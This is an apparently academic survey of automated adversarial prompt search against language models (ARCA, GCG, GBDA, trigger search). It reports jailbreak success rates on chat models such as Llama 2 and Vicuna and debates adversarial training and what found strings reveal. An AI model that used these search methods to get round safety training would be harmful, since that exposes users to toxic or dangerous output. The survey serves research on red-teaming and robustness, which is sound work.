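Summing scores for single tokens is a crude measure of toxicity because it ignores how words combine. Jones and colleagues first tried neural toxicity classifiers that read whole texts, but the search found non-toxic outputs that the classifier rated as toxic, much as trigger search had found text that the film-review classifier misjudged. A classifier that reads whole texts can have a weakness for certain combinations of tokens, which a fixed score for each token avoids. Jones and colleagues still used a neural classifier to produce these scores, but they ran it on one token at a time before the search. Storing the scores in a table also made φ exact and fast to compute.

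The search can still exploit mistakes in the table. The published list of toxic completions includes "Did you hear that quantum predicted miniature", which GPT-2 continued with "black hole". The language experiment has even clearer cases, such as the "French" prompt "chef chef", continued with "at the restaurant", and the "German" prompt "sow", continued with "the seeds". "Chef" is a word in both French and English. "Sow" is English, not German, but the model that scored the language of each token rated it as German, perhaps because German words such as "sowie" begin with it. Both prompts met the requirement without any change of language.

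Scoring each word separately also allows prompts whose words are harmless individually but not together. In one of the celebrity examples, "suspected" and "underage" follow a politician's name, which already suggests an accusation, and GPT-2 completes the phrase with a sexual crime. The completion is false and damaging, but less surprising than the objective implies.

Such mistakes do little harm in an audit, because a person can read the results and discard the bad ones. They do more harm when φ is used as a filter, the obvious alternative. A filter that blocks every high-scoring output also blocks harmless text, and Jones and colleagues cite evidence that this can mostly affect particular groups. Filtering also slows every reply, and a model steering a car can't just withhold an instruction. An audit can reveal a type of failure even if φ detects only some instances of it, but a filter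 would let the rest through.

Mistakes are harder to remove when a researcher needs a success rate over thousands of outputs. Mazeika and colleagues ban attacks from optimizing against the classifier that scores their benchmark, and they provide a second classifier for use during a search. On a set of labeled outputs, the scoring classifier made 41 errors and the second made 51, with 26 in common. Mazeika and colleagues consider the two distinct enough, but the second classifier shared 63% of the scoring classifier's errors, so keeping them separate reduces the problem without removing it.

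### Making the prompts readable

Left to itself, ARCA often returns gibberish. To get prompts that a person might plausibly write, Jones and colleagues added the average log-probability of the prompt's own tokens to the objective:

(1 / (m − 1)) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs from the second of the prompt's m tokens to the last. It is the negative logarithm of the prompt's perplexity, so maximizing it favors text that is likely under the model. Because this term trades off against the rest of the objective, Jones and colleagues tried several weights, including zero. They also fixed the first few words, for example "She said" or a celebrity's name followed by "is a". This guarantees that part of the prompt is natural and lets an auditor choose the subject. With both additions, ARCA found many obscene or defamatory completions about well-known people. They published examples from these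 runs instead of success rates, so it is unclear how much harder the search became.

The audited model also affects how natural the prompts are. In another comparison, Jones and colleagues searched GPT-2 and GPT-J for prompts that produce two-token toxic comments, without the perplexity term, and measured the prompts' log-perplexity under a larger model, GPT-3. It was 1.8 lower on average for the GPT-J prompts, or about six times lower in perplexity if the logarithms are natural. The difference appeared at every prompt length, ranging from 0.6 to 5.0. Jones and colleagues attribute it to GPT-J being the better model. A better model likely gives a phrase high probability mainly where it makes sense, so fewer nonsensical strings can produce it. But the two models also had different training data, so size may not explain everything. Random examples from GPT-J still include nonsense such as "try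 installing little" and "it utterly computer".

### What a failed search shows

If ARCA finds a harmless prompt with a toxic output, the model has certainly failed, barring a dispute over whether the prompt is harmless or the output toxic. If ARCA finds nothing, either no such pair exists or the search missed it. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to distinguish these two possibilities in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*

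They first used ARCA and GBDA to try to make models in a chat format write a short toxic phrase. The attacker controlled up to 30 tokens of a user's message but not the markers that follow it. With the searched tokens placed after the user's question, ARCA succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-2 and 61% on LLaMA, but only 8% on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to avoid toxic replies. GBDA's success rates were 16%, 10% and 1%. A developer could have taken the Vicuna results as a sign that safety training worked.

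Carlini and colleagues tested search methods on GPT-2 using problems they knew had solutions. They took fragments of Wikipedia text, put up to a million different token sequences in front of each, and recorded what the model wrote next. They then chose outputs that only about one sequence in a million produced. For example, GPT-2 nearly always writes "Obama" after "Barack", but if the text before it opens a bracket, the model may close the bracket instead. A search passed if it found any sequence that led to the chosen output.

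ARCA passed 11.1% of the tests and GBDA 3.1%. The rates rose to 30.6% and 9.5% when the searches could use ten times as many tokens as the known solution. These tests were harder than the task ARCA was designed for, because fixed text separated the searched tokens from the output. They also included no toxic outputs. Even so, the results show that a failed search can be weak evidence that no string exists. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a dangerous string exists. If the search finds existing strings 11% of the time, a failure lowers that chance only to 47%.

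Carlini and colleagues also attacked models that accept images, which an attacker can adjust almost continuously instead of having to choose among tokens. The attacks produced toxic text in every case. The researchers concluded that text models probably had the same weakness and that better searches would expose it.

A 2024 comparison by Mazeika and colleagues supports this prediction. They measured how often chat models complied with harmful requests, which is a different goal from eliciting toxic text, although some requests were for harassment or hate speech. The table gives the attack success rates for 200 requests that needed no extra context. Plain requests were sent alone, and the other methods added a searched string to them.

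| Chat model | Plain request | Trigger search (2019) | AutoPrompt (2020) | GBDA (2021) | GCG (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 17.0% | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 21.5% | 19.5% | 75.5% | 16.3% | 90.0% |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 12.5% | 66.0% | 77.0% | 24.1% | 87.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 83.0% | 82.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 90.5% |

On Vicuna, trigger search did slightly worse than the plain request, while GCG succeeded 90% of the time, so someone who had tested only trigger search would have concluded that searched strings didn't help. Zephyr usually complied without any string, so the older methods' high success rates on it are almost no evidence of how well the searches worked. Mazeika and colleagues had adapted the three older methods using ideas from GCG, so these aren't results for the original algorithms. They left out ARCA because its published code worked poorly for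 targets longer than a few tokens.

The amount of computation matters as well as the method. In *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, Rando and Vaiter (2026) searched without gradients for strings that elicit harmful replies but contain no request. At each step, their search tries five random tokens at one position of a 100-token string and keeps the best if it makes the start of a harmful reply more likely. With up to 100,000 trials per target, it succeeded for 62% of 50 targets on the same 7B Llama 2 chat model. On three other models of about that size, it succeeded for 52% (Gemma), 64% (Qwen 2.5) and 90% (Mistral). Rando and Vaiter judged replies throughout each search and counted the best one, so these figures would overstate how reliable a typical final string is. The results still show that such strings exist, since one working string is enough to prove that, and that a very simple search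 can find them.

### Token search in audits from 2026

Recent auditing research uses token search mostly as a baseline for other methods. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) tests several such searches on a problem with a known answer. The researchers instructed a chat model to love a certain animal, then had it continue thousands of number sequences. The task was to find the instruction from the numbers alone. The original prompt is the best possible answer, because Hu and colleagues prove that, on average, no other prompt makes the model's own replies more likely.

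In 20 runs each, GCG and GBDA never found a prompt that named the animal, though both made progress on the objective. GBDA lowered the average loss on the numbers from 0.523 with no prompt to 0.452, which is 63% of the way to the original prompt's 0.410. But its prompts were gibberish, and with them the model named the animal as its favorite only 9% of the time, compared with 98% for the original prompt and 4% for none. A string can therefore score well on an objective while missing the behavior the auditor wanted to find. The numbers give only a faint signal, and several of the older methods did recover related prompts when the hidden instruction showed openly in the replies.

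Hu and colleagues' own method named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. It first uses gradients to optimize a soft prompt, which can be changed in small steps. It then has the same model put the soft prompt into words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the sentences that best predict the numbers. The result is readable because the model writes fluently.

Like ARCA, *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) works on both the input and the output, but it aims for natural conversations, uses no token swaps, and needs only the model's next-token probabilities. For the input, it revises its conversational strategy after each round of scored attempts. For the output, it draws replies from a mixture of the model's usual probabilities and those the same model gives after an added prompt that encourages the unwanted behavior. An auditor therefore still has to check how likely the model is to write the reply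 unaided, whereas ARCA's greedy condition makes this check unnecessary. The method beat its baseline in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behavior, and it found harmful behavior in more models than earlier tests had suggested.

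## Three views of what found strings are worth

Developers can train a model on the strings that ARCA, GCG and similar searches find, or study the strings to see what the model has learned. Skeptics think the strings show only that the model is brittle and breaks on input unlike anything people send it.

### Strings as training material

The case for training on found strings starts from a gap in ordinary training. He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, searched for inputs that make small dialogue models likely to insult or threaten the user. They think such inputs exist because training teaches a model "what to say" but never "what not to say". One model was trained on technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, where people write about killing processes and joke that somebody's mother might kill them. The model generalized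 from this to "i will kill you", without learning that the phrase needs a context showing that the speaker isn't serious. Most of the malicious sentences the search elicited from this model never appeared in its training text, so deleting bad sentences from that text would not have been enough to prevent them.

The unlikelihood loss supplies the missing signal, but only for the inputs it is applied to. Welleck and colleagues note that the token-level version of their method penalizes tokens only after prefixes taken from the training text. A model can behave well after all of those prefixes and still insult someone after an input that the training text lacks. Manual testing can't find every such input either because, as Mazeika and colleagues argue, it cannot cover the long tail of rare situations that a model may encounter.

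A search targets inputs that make the unwanted output likely, which is where the unlikelihood loss has a useful gradient. It can also be repeated after every fix, which matters because a model that has unlearned an insult after one string may still produce it after another. Mazeika and colleagues therefore train on a pool of harmful prompts that the search keeps updating as the model changes, rather than on a fixed collection.

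People who hold this view don't mind that the strings are gibberish. He and Glass want an assistant that never replies with abuse, whatever the user types. Mazeika and colleagues contrast this aim with that of older research on attacks. An attack on an image classifier changes the image too little to alter the correct answer, and training against it should keep the model's answer stable under such small changes. Attacks on chat models may use any input, and the training should remove the harmful output.

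### Training as a contest with the search

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that an attack has chosen against it, usually with new attacks as the model changes. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input such as a photograph, y for its correct label, and δ for a change that the attacker may make to x. The inner maximization searches for the change that raises the loss L the most. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the average of that worst loss over the training examples. Unlike ordinary training, which minimizes the loss on typical inputs, this form counts only the worst version of each input that the attacker can reach.

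Trigger search and unlikelihood training fit together in the same way. Let U = −Σ log(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token of an unwanted text. Trigger search holds the weights fixed and looks for a trigger t that minimizes Σ log(1 − pᵢ), which is the same as maximizing U. Unlikelihood training holds the input fixed and looks for weights that minimize U. Wallace and colleagues wanted to attack a model and Welleck and colleagues wanted to cure repetition, but their formulas are the two halves of one problem:

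min over θ of max over t of E[ U(θ, t) ]

Suppose the unwanted text is a single insulting token with a probability of 0.2 after ordinary input, so that U is 0.22. A search finds a trigger that raises the probability to 0.6 and U to 0.92. Training on that trigger lowers both its probability of producing the token and its U to 0.05. A second search finds a different trigger with a probability of 0.3 and a U of 0.36. The model has improved, since its worst known case fell from 0.92 to 0.36, but a developer who retested only the old trigger would think the model much safer than it is.

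The formula for universal triggers puts the maximum outside the average because the same trigger has to be used on every input. In the formula for images, the maximum is inside the average, since the attack can choose a separate change for each image. The best single trigger can't do better on average than the best string chosen separately for each input, so a model that resists universal triggers may still fail against tailored ones.

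Later methods keep this structure with different losses. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write Mazeika and colleagues' training loss as the average of three terms:

−log p(s | x*) − log(1 − p(b | x*)) − log p(a | u)

In this formula, x* is the prompt that makes the harmful reply b most likely, s is a safe reply such as a refusal, and a is a good answer to an ordinary instruction u. The first term teaches the model what to write instead of b, the second makes b less likely, and the third keeps the model useful. GCG finds x* by minimizing −log p(b | x), so the search raises the same probability that the second term lowers. If b is a single token with a probability of 0.01, the search's gradient is 99 times as large as the second term's, so the second term has little effect until the search has made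 b likely.

He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, directly lower the log-probability of a malicious sentence. This update would keep lowering it even after the sentence had become very rare, so they stop once their test no longer flags the sentence as too likely. They distinguish this from adversarial training, which teaches a model the right response to an attacked input, because their method only teaches it to avoid a wrong one. This is useful when the input is gibberish, since it is hard to say what the right reply would be. Mazeika and colleagues avoid that problem by always using the same refusal.

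The weak point of the scheme is the inner maximization. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, consider a token search arguably too computationally demanding to run during training. A search costs little compared with paying people to write test inputs, but it takes much more compute than an ordinary training step. Xhonneux and colleagues instead make small changes to the prompt's embeddings, which is much faster but no longer yields strings. A failed search is also weak evidence that training worked, because the model may only have become harder to search.

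### Strings as signs of brittleness

The opposing argument is that a developer should care about what happens to users, and users don't type jumbled word fragments. This is why Perez and colleagues want well-formed test inputs. How often a model insults people depends on two things for each input x: the share q(x) of conversations that contain it and the chance h(x) that the model answers it with an insult. The overall rate is

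Σ q(x) · h(x)

A token search maximizes the chance that a string elicits toxic text, but ignores how often users would send that string. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a certain ordinary question, and the model answers it with an insult 5% of the time. That makes five insults per million conversations. A string found by search that elicits an insult 90% of the time adds none if nobody sends it.

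Representative tests are also informative when they find no failures. If thousands of generated questions elicit no offensive replies, Perez and colleagues take this as evidence that the risk is low for questions of that kind. A found string can't support such an estimate, because the search selected it for causing a failure.

Perez and colleagues also object that earlier work did not examine whether its adversarial inputs help explain where and why models are harmful. They call the inputs either "arbitrary", such as a change to one seemingly random character, or "unintelligible", such as the GPT-2 trigger. Fluent questions are easier to learn from because a developer can group them by topic, trace an offensive reply to jokes in the training data and remove the jokes. With a jumble of fragments, the only obvious repair is to block that jumble.

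One reply is that attackers will send such strings on purpose. Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, answer that a defender can easily spot them by using a second language model to flag their high perplexity before the chatbot replies. They add that these strings can't work on a voice assistant, since its input comes from speech recognition and has to resemble human language. They worry more about natural-looking triggers, which an attacker could get past such a check and an ordinary user could enter by accident.

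None of these researchers reject automatic search. Mehrabi and colleagues build their own attack on trigger search, and Perez and colleagues use a language model to generate questions. He and Glass admit that most of the inputs they found were ungrammatical and unlikely to come from real users, and they ran further searches that required fluent input. The claim that gibberish strings show *only* brittleness is stronger than the complaints about them. It depends on the assumptions that failures on gibberish have different causes from failures on ordinary language and that filters can keep the gibberish out.

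### Strings as instruments of analysis

Wallace and colleagues disagree with the first of these assumptions. A trigger that works on any input can't depend on the quirks of one film review, so they expect it to exploit a general pattern in the model. Their clearest example comes from models that decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The search found that adding the word "nobody" makes these models predict a contradiction for almost every pair, and that word is strongly associated with contradictions in the training data. The trigger showed that the models were using the word as a shortcut instead of comparing the sentences.

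The argument is harder to make for toxic text because Wallace and colleagues concede that their GPT-2 triggers are nonsensical. Since many different triggers work about equally well, the evidence would have to come from their effect on the model rather than their wording.

A more general version of the argument comes from research on images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, start from the idea that a classifier will use any pattern that helps it predict the label. Some of these patterns, or features, are brittle, meaning that they are reliable on ordinary images but a tiny change can reverse them. On this account, an attack on a brittle feature exploits a real regularity that the model has learned from the data, not a malfunction. It also explains why the same attack often works on several models, since classifiers trained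 on similar data should learn similar brittle features.

*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to text. The researchers shuffle the words of a natural sentence, insert exclamation marks, and run a gradient-guided search for replacement tokens that make several models likely to translate the result back into the original. The strings look like noise to people, but models not used in the search can answer questions about their content. Duan and colleagues therefore argue that the strings carry usable features and aren't glitches of one model. But these strings were designed to have a meaning, and they keep many words of the original sentence. A toxicity trigger has no original sentence, so the argument applies to it only by analogy.

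Research on images also gives reasons for doubt. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that brittle features useful in one learning paradigm, or general way of training a model, lose most of their value in another. If so, they may reflect the training method as much as the data. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) takes a middle position, arguing that odd-looking attacks rely on the same underlying patterns as robust features and only appear meaningless. If this were also true of text, a nonsensical trigger could draw on the same association between a group and an insult as a plainly hateful sentence.

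One result suggests that the outputs, at least, are not arbitrary. In an earlier paper, He and Glass also searched for inputs that would make their models likely to write random sequences of common words, and found none. A failed search proves little, but the result fits the idea that a trigger can elicit only text that the model was already fairly likely to write in some context. If so, an insult after a nonsensical string would show that the model had learned to produce the insult, even if the string itself meant nothing.

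### Where the views are compatible

A string can be useless for analysis and still be worth training on. For example, a string might elicit an insult only because a rare token ended up with a strange embedding. Such a string reveals nothing about what the model associates with any group, and no user will send it. But it can still serve as a training negative, which only has to make an unacceptable output likely. Penalizing the insult after this string makes it less likely there, and perhaps also after other inputs, because the model processes them with the same weights.

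A found string can also show what a model has learned without being useful to train against. ARCA found that GPT-2 continues "guinea" with "pig", which shows exactly which phrase the model has learned, but training against that output would only teach it to avoid the name of an animal. Similarly, a model that learned to ignore the word "nobody" would lose real information, since the word often does signal a contradiction. It would be better to change the training data so that the word is a less reliable shortcut.

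A developer can also agree with Perez and colleagues about ordinary users and still train on gibberish, because fluent questions help show that normal conversations are safe, while adversarial training aims to produce a model that nobody can provoke. This training can be useful even with a perplexity filter. Mazeika and colleagues recommend combining filters with defenses inside the model, since either can fail.

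### Where their predictions differ

The views conflict over four questions of fact. One is whether the strings reflect learned content or only brittleness. If they reflect learned content, triggers should match regularities that researchers can find independently in the training data, as the trigger "nobody" does, and changing the data should change the triggers. If they show only brittleness, repeated searches should return strings that have nothing in common except their effect. The case for training on the strings is compatible with either result, provided the search keeps finding inputs that make the bad output likely.

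The second question is whether the strings transfer to other models. Strings that exploit patterns in the data should also work on models trained on similar data, even models with a different design, while strings that exploit accidents in one model's weights should fail on other models, except perhaps closely related ones. For training, transfer mainly affects how much searching developers have to do, because they can share strings that transfer but otherwise each has to run a separate search.

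The three views also lead to different predictions about unnatural wording. If gibberish and ordinary language cause failures for different reasons, a search restricted to fluent triggers should be much less successful or find different failures, and a perplexity filter should block nearly all the triggers that work. If the wording is incidental, fluent inputs should produce the same outputs through the same associations. Those who train on found strings expect the output to matter more than the wording, so negative examples collected with gibberish should also help against fluent attacks.

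The last question is what a model learns from such training. If the strings show only brittleness, the model should learn to handle gibberish, or just the kind that one search method produces, and react to ordinary provocations as before. Supporters of training predict that the insult will also become less likely after inputs the search never tried, and that new searches will fail more often. If the strings draw on learned patterns, training against a string that uses a real association should weaken that association in ordinary language too, including in harmless sentences that depend on it. Training against a string that works by accident should change little else.

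## Whether found strings reveal what a model has learned

Wallace and colleagues examined the training data of their inference models to see whether triggers match regularities in it. These models label a second sentence as following from a first, contradicting it, or doing neither.

### Counting words in the training data

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

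PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Suppose a third of the training examples are contradictions. A word that occurs 3,000 times, 2,900 of them in contradictions, occurs there 2.9 times as often as expected by chance, so its PMI is log 2.9, or 1.06 with natural logarithms. A word that occurs under each label as often as expected scores 0. Rare words distort the ranking, because a word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, gets the highest possible score, log 3 or 1.10. Wallace and colleagues therefore add 100 to every count, which lowers the rare word's score to 0.01 but the common word's only to 1.00.

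"Nobody", the contradiction trigger mentioned earlier, has the highest PMI with the contradiction label of any word in the data. The other nine contradiction triggers that Wallace and colleagues list, including "nothing", "sleeping" and "zombies", all rank above the 97th percentile. Across the three labels, 23 of 30 trigger words rank above the 95th percentile, when one or two would be expected by chance. Most of the exceptions are words meant to make the models predict that the second sentence follows from the first, and attacks of that kind mostly failed. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models make this prediction when the two sentences share many words, which a fixed trigger can't ensure.

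They also tried the reverse, using high-PMI words as triggers without any search. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked" to the second sentence cut one model's accuracy from 89% to less than 4% on pairs where that sentence followed from the first. This result is hard to explain if the triggers exploit accidents in the model's weights, because someone with only the training data could have built the attack.

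The result was less clear for models that answer questions by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. The attack puts a false answer before the paragraph, surrounded by words found through the search. Wallace and colleagues computed the PMI between each type of question and the words within four tokens of the correct answer. "Because" ranks first among words that precede the answers to "why" questions, and the searched trigger does contain it, but it also contains "how", which never occurs in that position. Triggers built only from high-PMI words also did poorly. For "why" questions, the best of twenty such triggers never worked, while the searched trigger worked 32% of the time. For "who" questions, the figures were 26% and 48%.

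In another test, the researchers cut each question down to its question word, and the attack succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96% of the time for "why". The model largely selected a phrase of the right type, such as a name after "who". Counting single words doesn't detect this learned pattern, so a trigger word with low PMI can still depend on something the model learned.

### The group name in GPT-2's trigger

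Nobody outside OpenAI can make such a count for GPT-2, because the company never released the training text. The best available evidence is the earlier test. The group's name alone produced explicit racism in only 2 of 100 samples, while the trigger still worked when another group's name was used. Allowing for chance in so small a sample, the true rate for the name alone is probably below about 7%. Wallace and colleagues give no count for the replacement names.

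If the trigger had worked mainly by exploiting GPT-2's associations with one group, the group's name alone should have elicited more toxic text, and replacing the name should have changed the output more.

The test doesn't explain how the other five tokens produce the hostility. Some of them are in capitals, and the jumble may resemble the start of an angry web post, in which case GPT-2 has learned how such posts continue. Or the fragments may happen to push the model's internal state toward hostile text. Researchers could help separate these explanations by counting how often the five tokens elicit abuse with no name after them, and how often the name elicits abuse after five random fragments.

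### Topics and stances

Heidenreich and Williams (2021), in *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, repeated the GPT-2 search with four other subjects: vaccine safety, human-caused climate change, the shape of the Earth, and PizzaGate, a debunked conspiracy theory. For each subject they wrote three sets of target sentences, one supporting a claim, one opposing it, and one mixing the two. They found 50 triggers for each set and labeled 20 texts per trigger, 12,000 texts in all.

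Vaccine triggers produced text on the subject 83% to 88% of the time on average, depending on the set of targets, and climate triggers did so 73% to 86% of the time. The averages were only 17% to 50% for PizzaGate and 6% to 19% for the shape of the Earth. A likely reason is that GPT-2's training text contained much more about vaccines and climate. Even for the harder subjects, the search often found at least one good trigger. The best of 50 flat-Earth triggers stayed on the subject in 75% of its texts, but luck probably played a part, because each trigger was judged on only 20 texts.

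The stance of the texts is better evidence of what the model had learned. Climate triggers tended to elicit text that accepts human-caused climate change, and vaccine triggers tended to elicit text against vaccines. Target sentences that took the opposite side weakened these tendencies but, on average, didn't reverse them, so the leaning must have come from GPT-2 rather than the search. For PizzaGate and the flat Earth, the stance followed the targets more closely, but so few texts were on topic that Heidenreich and Williams avoid broad conclusions.

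The 40 most frequent tokens in the flat-Earth triggers include "Illuminati", "Hitler" and "WTC" (World Trade Center), which are unrelated to the Earth's shape. Heidenreich and Williams suggest that people who write about a flat Earth may well write about other conspiracies too, but add that this doesn't explain fragments such as "fff". In a poster on the same study, they leave open whether triggers exist because of the data, the modeling strategy or some combination.

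### Gibberish that produces exact sentences

A trigger for racist text succeeds if the model writes any of many possible racist outputs. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) set a stricter task. They used GCG to search for 20-token prompts that make a chat model write one particular sentence word for word. They took 200 target sentences from each of four sources, one of them a collection of threats, profanity and discriminatory statements. The table gives the share of targets for which the search succeeded.

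| Chat model | Wikipedia | News headlines | Company emails | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna 13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

Toxic text was the easiest target for all four models, although their training was supposed to prevent them from producing it. Cherepanova and Zou attribute this to how natural the targets are to the models. Toxic text and Wikipedia sentences had the lowest average perplexity, and the search succeeded less than 3% of the time for strings of random tokens. However, they found no clear trend between perplexity and success among individual sentences. Shorter targets were also much easier. On Llama 2 7B, the success rate was 71% for targets of up to ten tokens and below 10% for those of more than 22. If the toxic sentences were shorter than the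 others, that could explain part of their higher success rate.

Cherepanova and Zou also ran an experiment that comes close to directly testing whether the strings depend on what a model has learned. Other researchers had fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to forget the Harry Potter books. Cherepanova and Zou searched for prompts that elicit 60 sentences about the books, and succeeded for 66% of the sentences on the original model but only 36% on the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuning made the strings harder to find, as one would expect if they draw on learned content. The 36% success rate may mean that the model hadn't fully forgotten the books, or that a prompt can get a model to produce a sentence it hasn't learned.

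The prompts also contain traces of where the targets came from. Those for Wikipedia sentences often include "wiki" or "ipedia", which never occur in the sentences, and those for headlines sometimes include "news" or "title". On average, about two of the 20 tokens came from the target, and prompts with more of them were not significantly more successful. Cherepanova and Zou also measured how uncertain each token is given the one before it. By this measure, the prompts were about a fifth of the way from random strings to natural text, so the order of their tokens was not entirely random.

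Small edits usually make the prompts fail. Removing or replacing a single token made more than 70% of the successful prompts fail, and changing two or more tokens made over 90% fail. Moving at least four tokens made more than 95% fail, and deleting the punctuation made 97% of Llama 2's prompts fail. This suggests that the exact combination of tokens is largely accidental, although the test is strict because it counts any change in the output's wording as a failure. GPT-2's racist trigger, which only had to elicit a kind of text, still worked after the group name was changed.

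Such a prompt doesn't show that a model tends to write the sentence. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries up to 15 bits of information, so a 20-token prompt can carry 300 bits, twice as much as an arbitrary ten-token sentence needs. In principle, the search can encode the whole sentence in the prompt for the model to decode. GPT-2's trigger is better evidence of what the model has learned. It has only six tokens, and it led to many different racist texts that the search had never specified, so the model must have supplied most of their content.

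### Unnatural versions of ordinary text

Duan and colleagues deliberately searched for strings that models can decode. Starting from a sentence's shuffled words, their search maximizes

Σ log P(S | x, t; M)

where S is the original sentence, x is the string, t is a task such as translation, and the sum runs over tasks and over two chat models M, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Each model's gradients suggest replacements, and the search keeps the candidate that scores best on both models together. In a check, 56% of the strings for one set of texts and 66% for another translated back into exactly the original words.

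The researchers then asked models ordinary questions about the content of the strings. One test used facts about invented companies and people, so models couldn't answer from memory. The other used 100 easy arithmetic word problems. As a baseline, the researchers asked the same questions after the shuffled words with exclamation marks, as they were before any search.

| Test | Models | Original text | Shuffled words | Searched string |
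|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | The two used in the search | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Invented facts | Five others | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Word problems | The two used in the search | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Word problems | Five others | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The five other models included GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3, and all five did better with the searched strings than with shuffled words in both tests, so the strings do not work only because of a quirk in one model's weights. But the models also answered about half of the questions on invented facts from shuffled words alone, which means that much of the information was in the words themselves, regardless of their order.

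To find out how much the search adds, Duan and colleagues kept the 70% of tokens that most influenced the output and mixed in random ones. On the word problems, four models scored 16% to 28% with these strings, compared with 41% to 75% with the searched strings. The comparison is not entirely fair. In the example they publish, a problem about the arms of starfish, the cut-down version is missing the number 14, which is needed to solve the problem, while the searched string still contains it.

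Their other results also suggest that the strings depend on the surviving words. When they removed tokens one at a time, removing those from the original sentence usually changed the model's final internal state the most. When they barred the original words from the search, the strings worked much worse. The models' internal representations of a string and its original also became similar mainly after the models had processed the question, which indicates what information is needed.

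Duan and colleagues also used the strings for training. They took 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, shortened the instructions, replaced each with an unnatural version, and fine-tuned three models on the resulting pairs. In a standard comparison of chat replies, these models did about as well as models trained on the readable instructions, with an average win rate close to 50%. Models trained with random tokens or nothing in place of the instructions did clearly worse in that comparison, but on a second benchmark the gap was sometimes small. Gemma 2 9B scored 60.5% there after training on either readable or unnatural instructions and 58.2% after training with none, so it had learned most of what it needed for that benchmark from the answers.

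Models trained on unnatural arithmetic problems also did better on new problems of that kind, averaging 31.8% accuracy, compared with 20.6% after training on readable problems and 11.9% after training with random tokens. The strings therefore share patterns that a model can learn. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that training on unnatural text didn't match training on readable text overall for arithmetic, though it did for general instructions.

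### Inside the model

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023, *Unnatural language processing*) looked beyond inputs and outputs to activity inside the model. They compared AutoPrompt strings with handwritten prompts on two small models. On the larger one, the strings elicited the right fact 46% of the time and the handwritten prompts 29%. But the two kinds of prompt activated largely different units. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap between different kinds of prompt was at most 26, compared with 33 to 66 for prompts of the same kind. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that models have by chance developed a separate pathway for unnatural language. If so, found strings would reveal little about how a model handles ordinary text.

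Later studies pair each found string with a natural prompt that has the same effect. This approach comes from *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023). In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) used it on models whose training data is public, so they could again run counts on that data. They searched for ten-token strings that make Pythia 6.9B write a given continuation, then deleted and replaced tokens one by one.

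They found four kinds of token:

- The last token usually leads naturally into the continuation. Most pairs of neighboring tokens inside the strings never occur in the training data, but the pair formed by the last token and the first token of the output is about as common as a pair in ordinary text.
- Keywords are loosely related to the output in meaning, and only similar words can replace them, such as "Iran" for "Tehran".
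- Fillers have to be there, but hundreds of unrelated tokens would do as well.
- The remaining tokens do nothing. The researchers could delete at least one from 73% of the strings, probably because the search had to fill ten places whether it needed them or not.

One string that makes the model write "attack the body's own tissues" contains "autoimmune" and "antibodies", followed by several meaningless fragments and "they". A reader can easily see which parts matter. Rakotonirina and three colleagues marked the tokens that looked important to them. These had a median of 2 possible replacements, compared with 15 for the rest. Some of the same deletions and replacements had similar effects on natural prompts, so the researchers think the strings exploit the way models process language in general rather than a special pathway.

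Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied such pairs in 17 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Their results lie between these two positions. A simple classifier could distinguish found strings from natural prompts using a few of the model's activations, which fits the idea that found strings use a separate pathway. But switching off the activations that differed most disrupted both kinds of prompt about equally in most layers, though the researchers had expected it to disrupt the found strings more. In chat models, the predictions from the two kinds of prompt were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and came together again in the last few.

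Melamed and colleagues also found that the strings use tokens that are rarer in the training data than those in natural prompts. A rare token appears in few training examples, so its embedding may still partly reflect its random starting values. The researchers suspect that such tokens give the search a stronger signal. Their finding is the best evidence that some of the strings' wording is accidental.

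### Learned abuse and accidental wording

A string can depend both on learned associations and on accidents in one model's weights. In the string about autoimmune disease, "antibodies" is related to the output in a way that any model trained on medical text should learn, but the fragments beside it may work only on Pythia.

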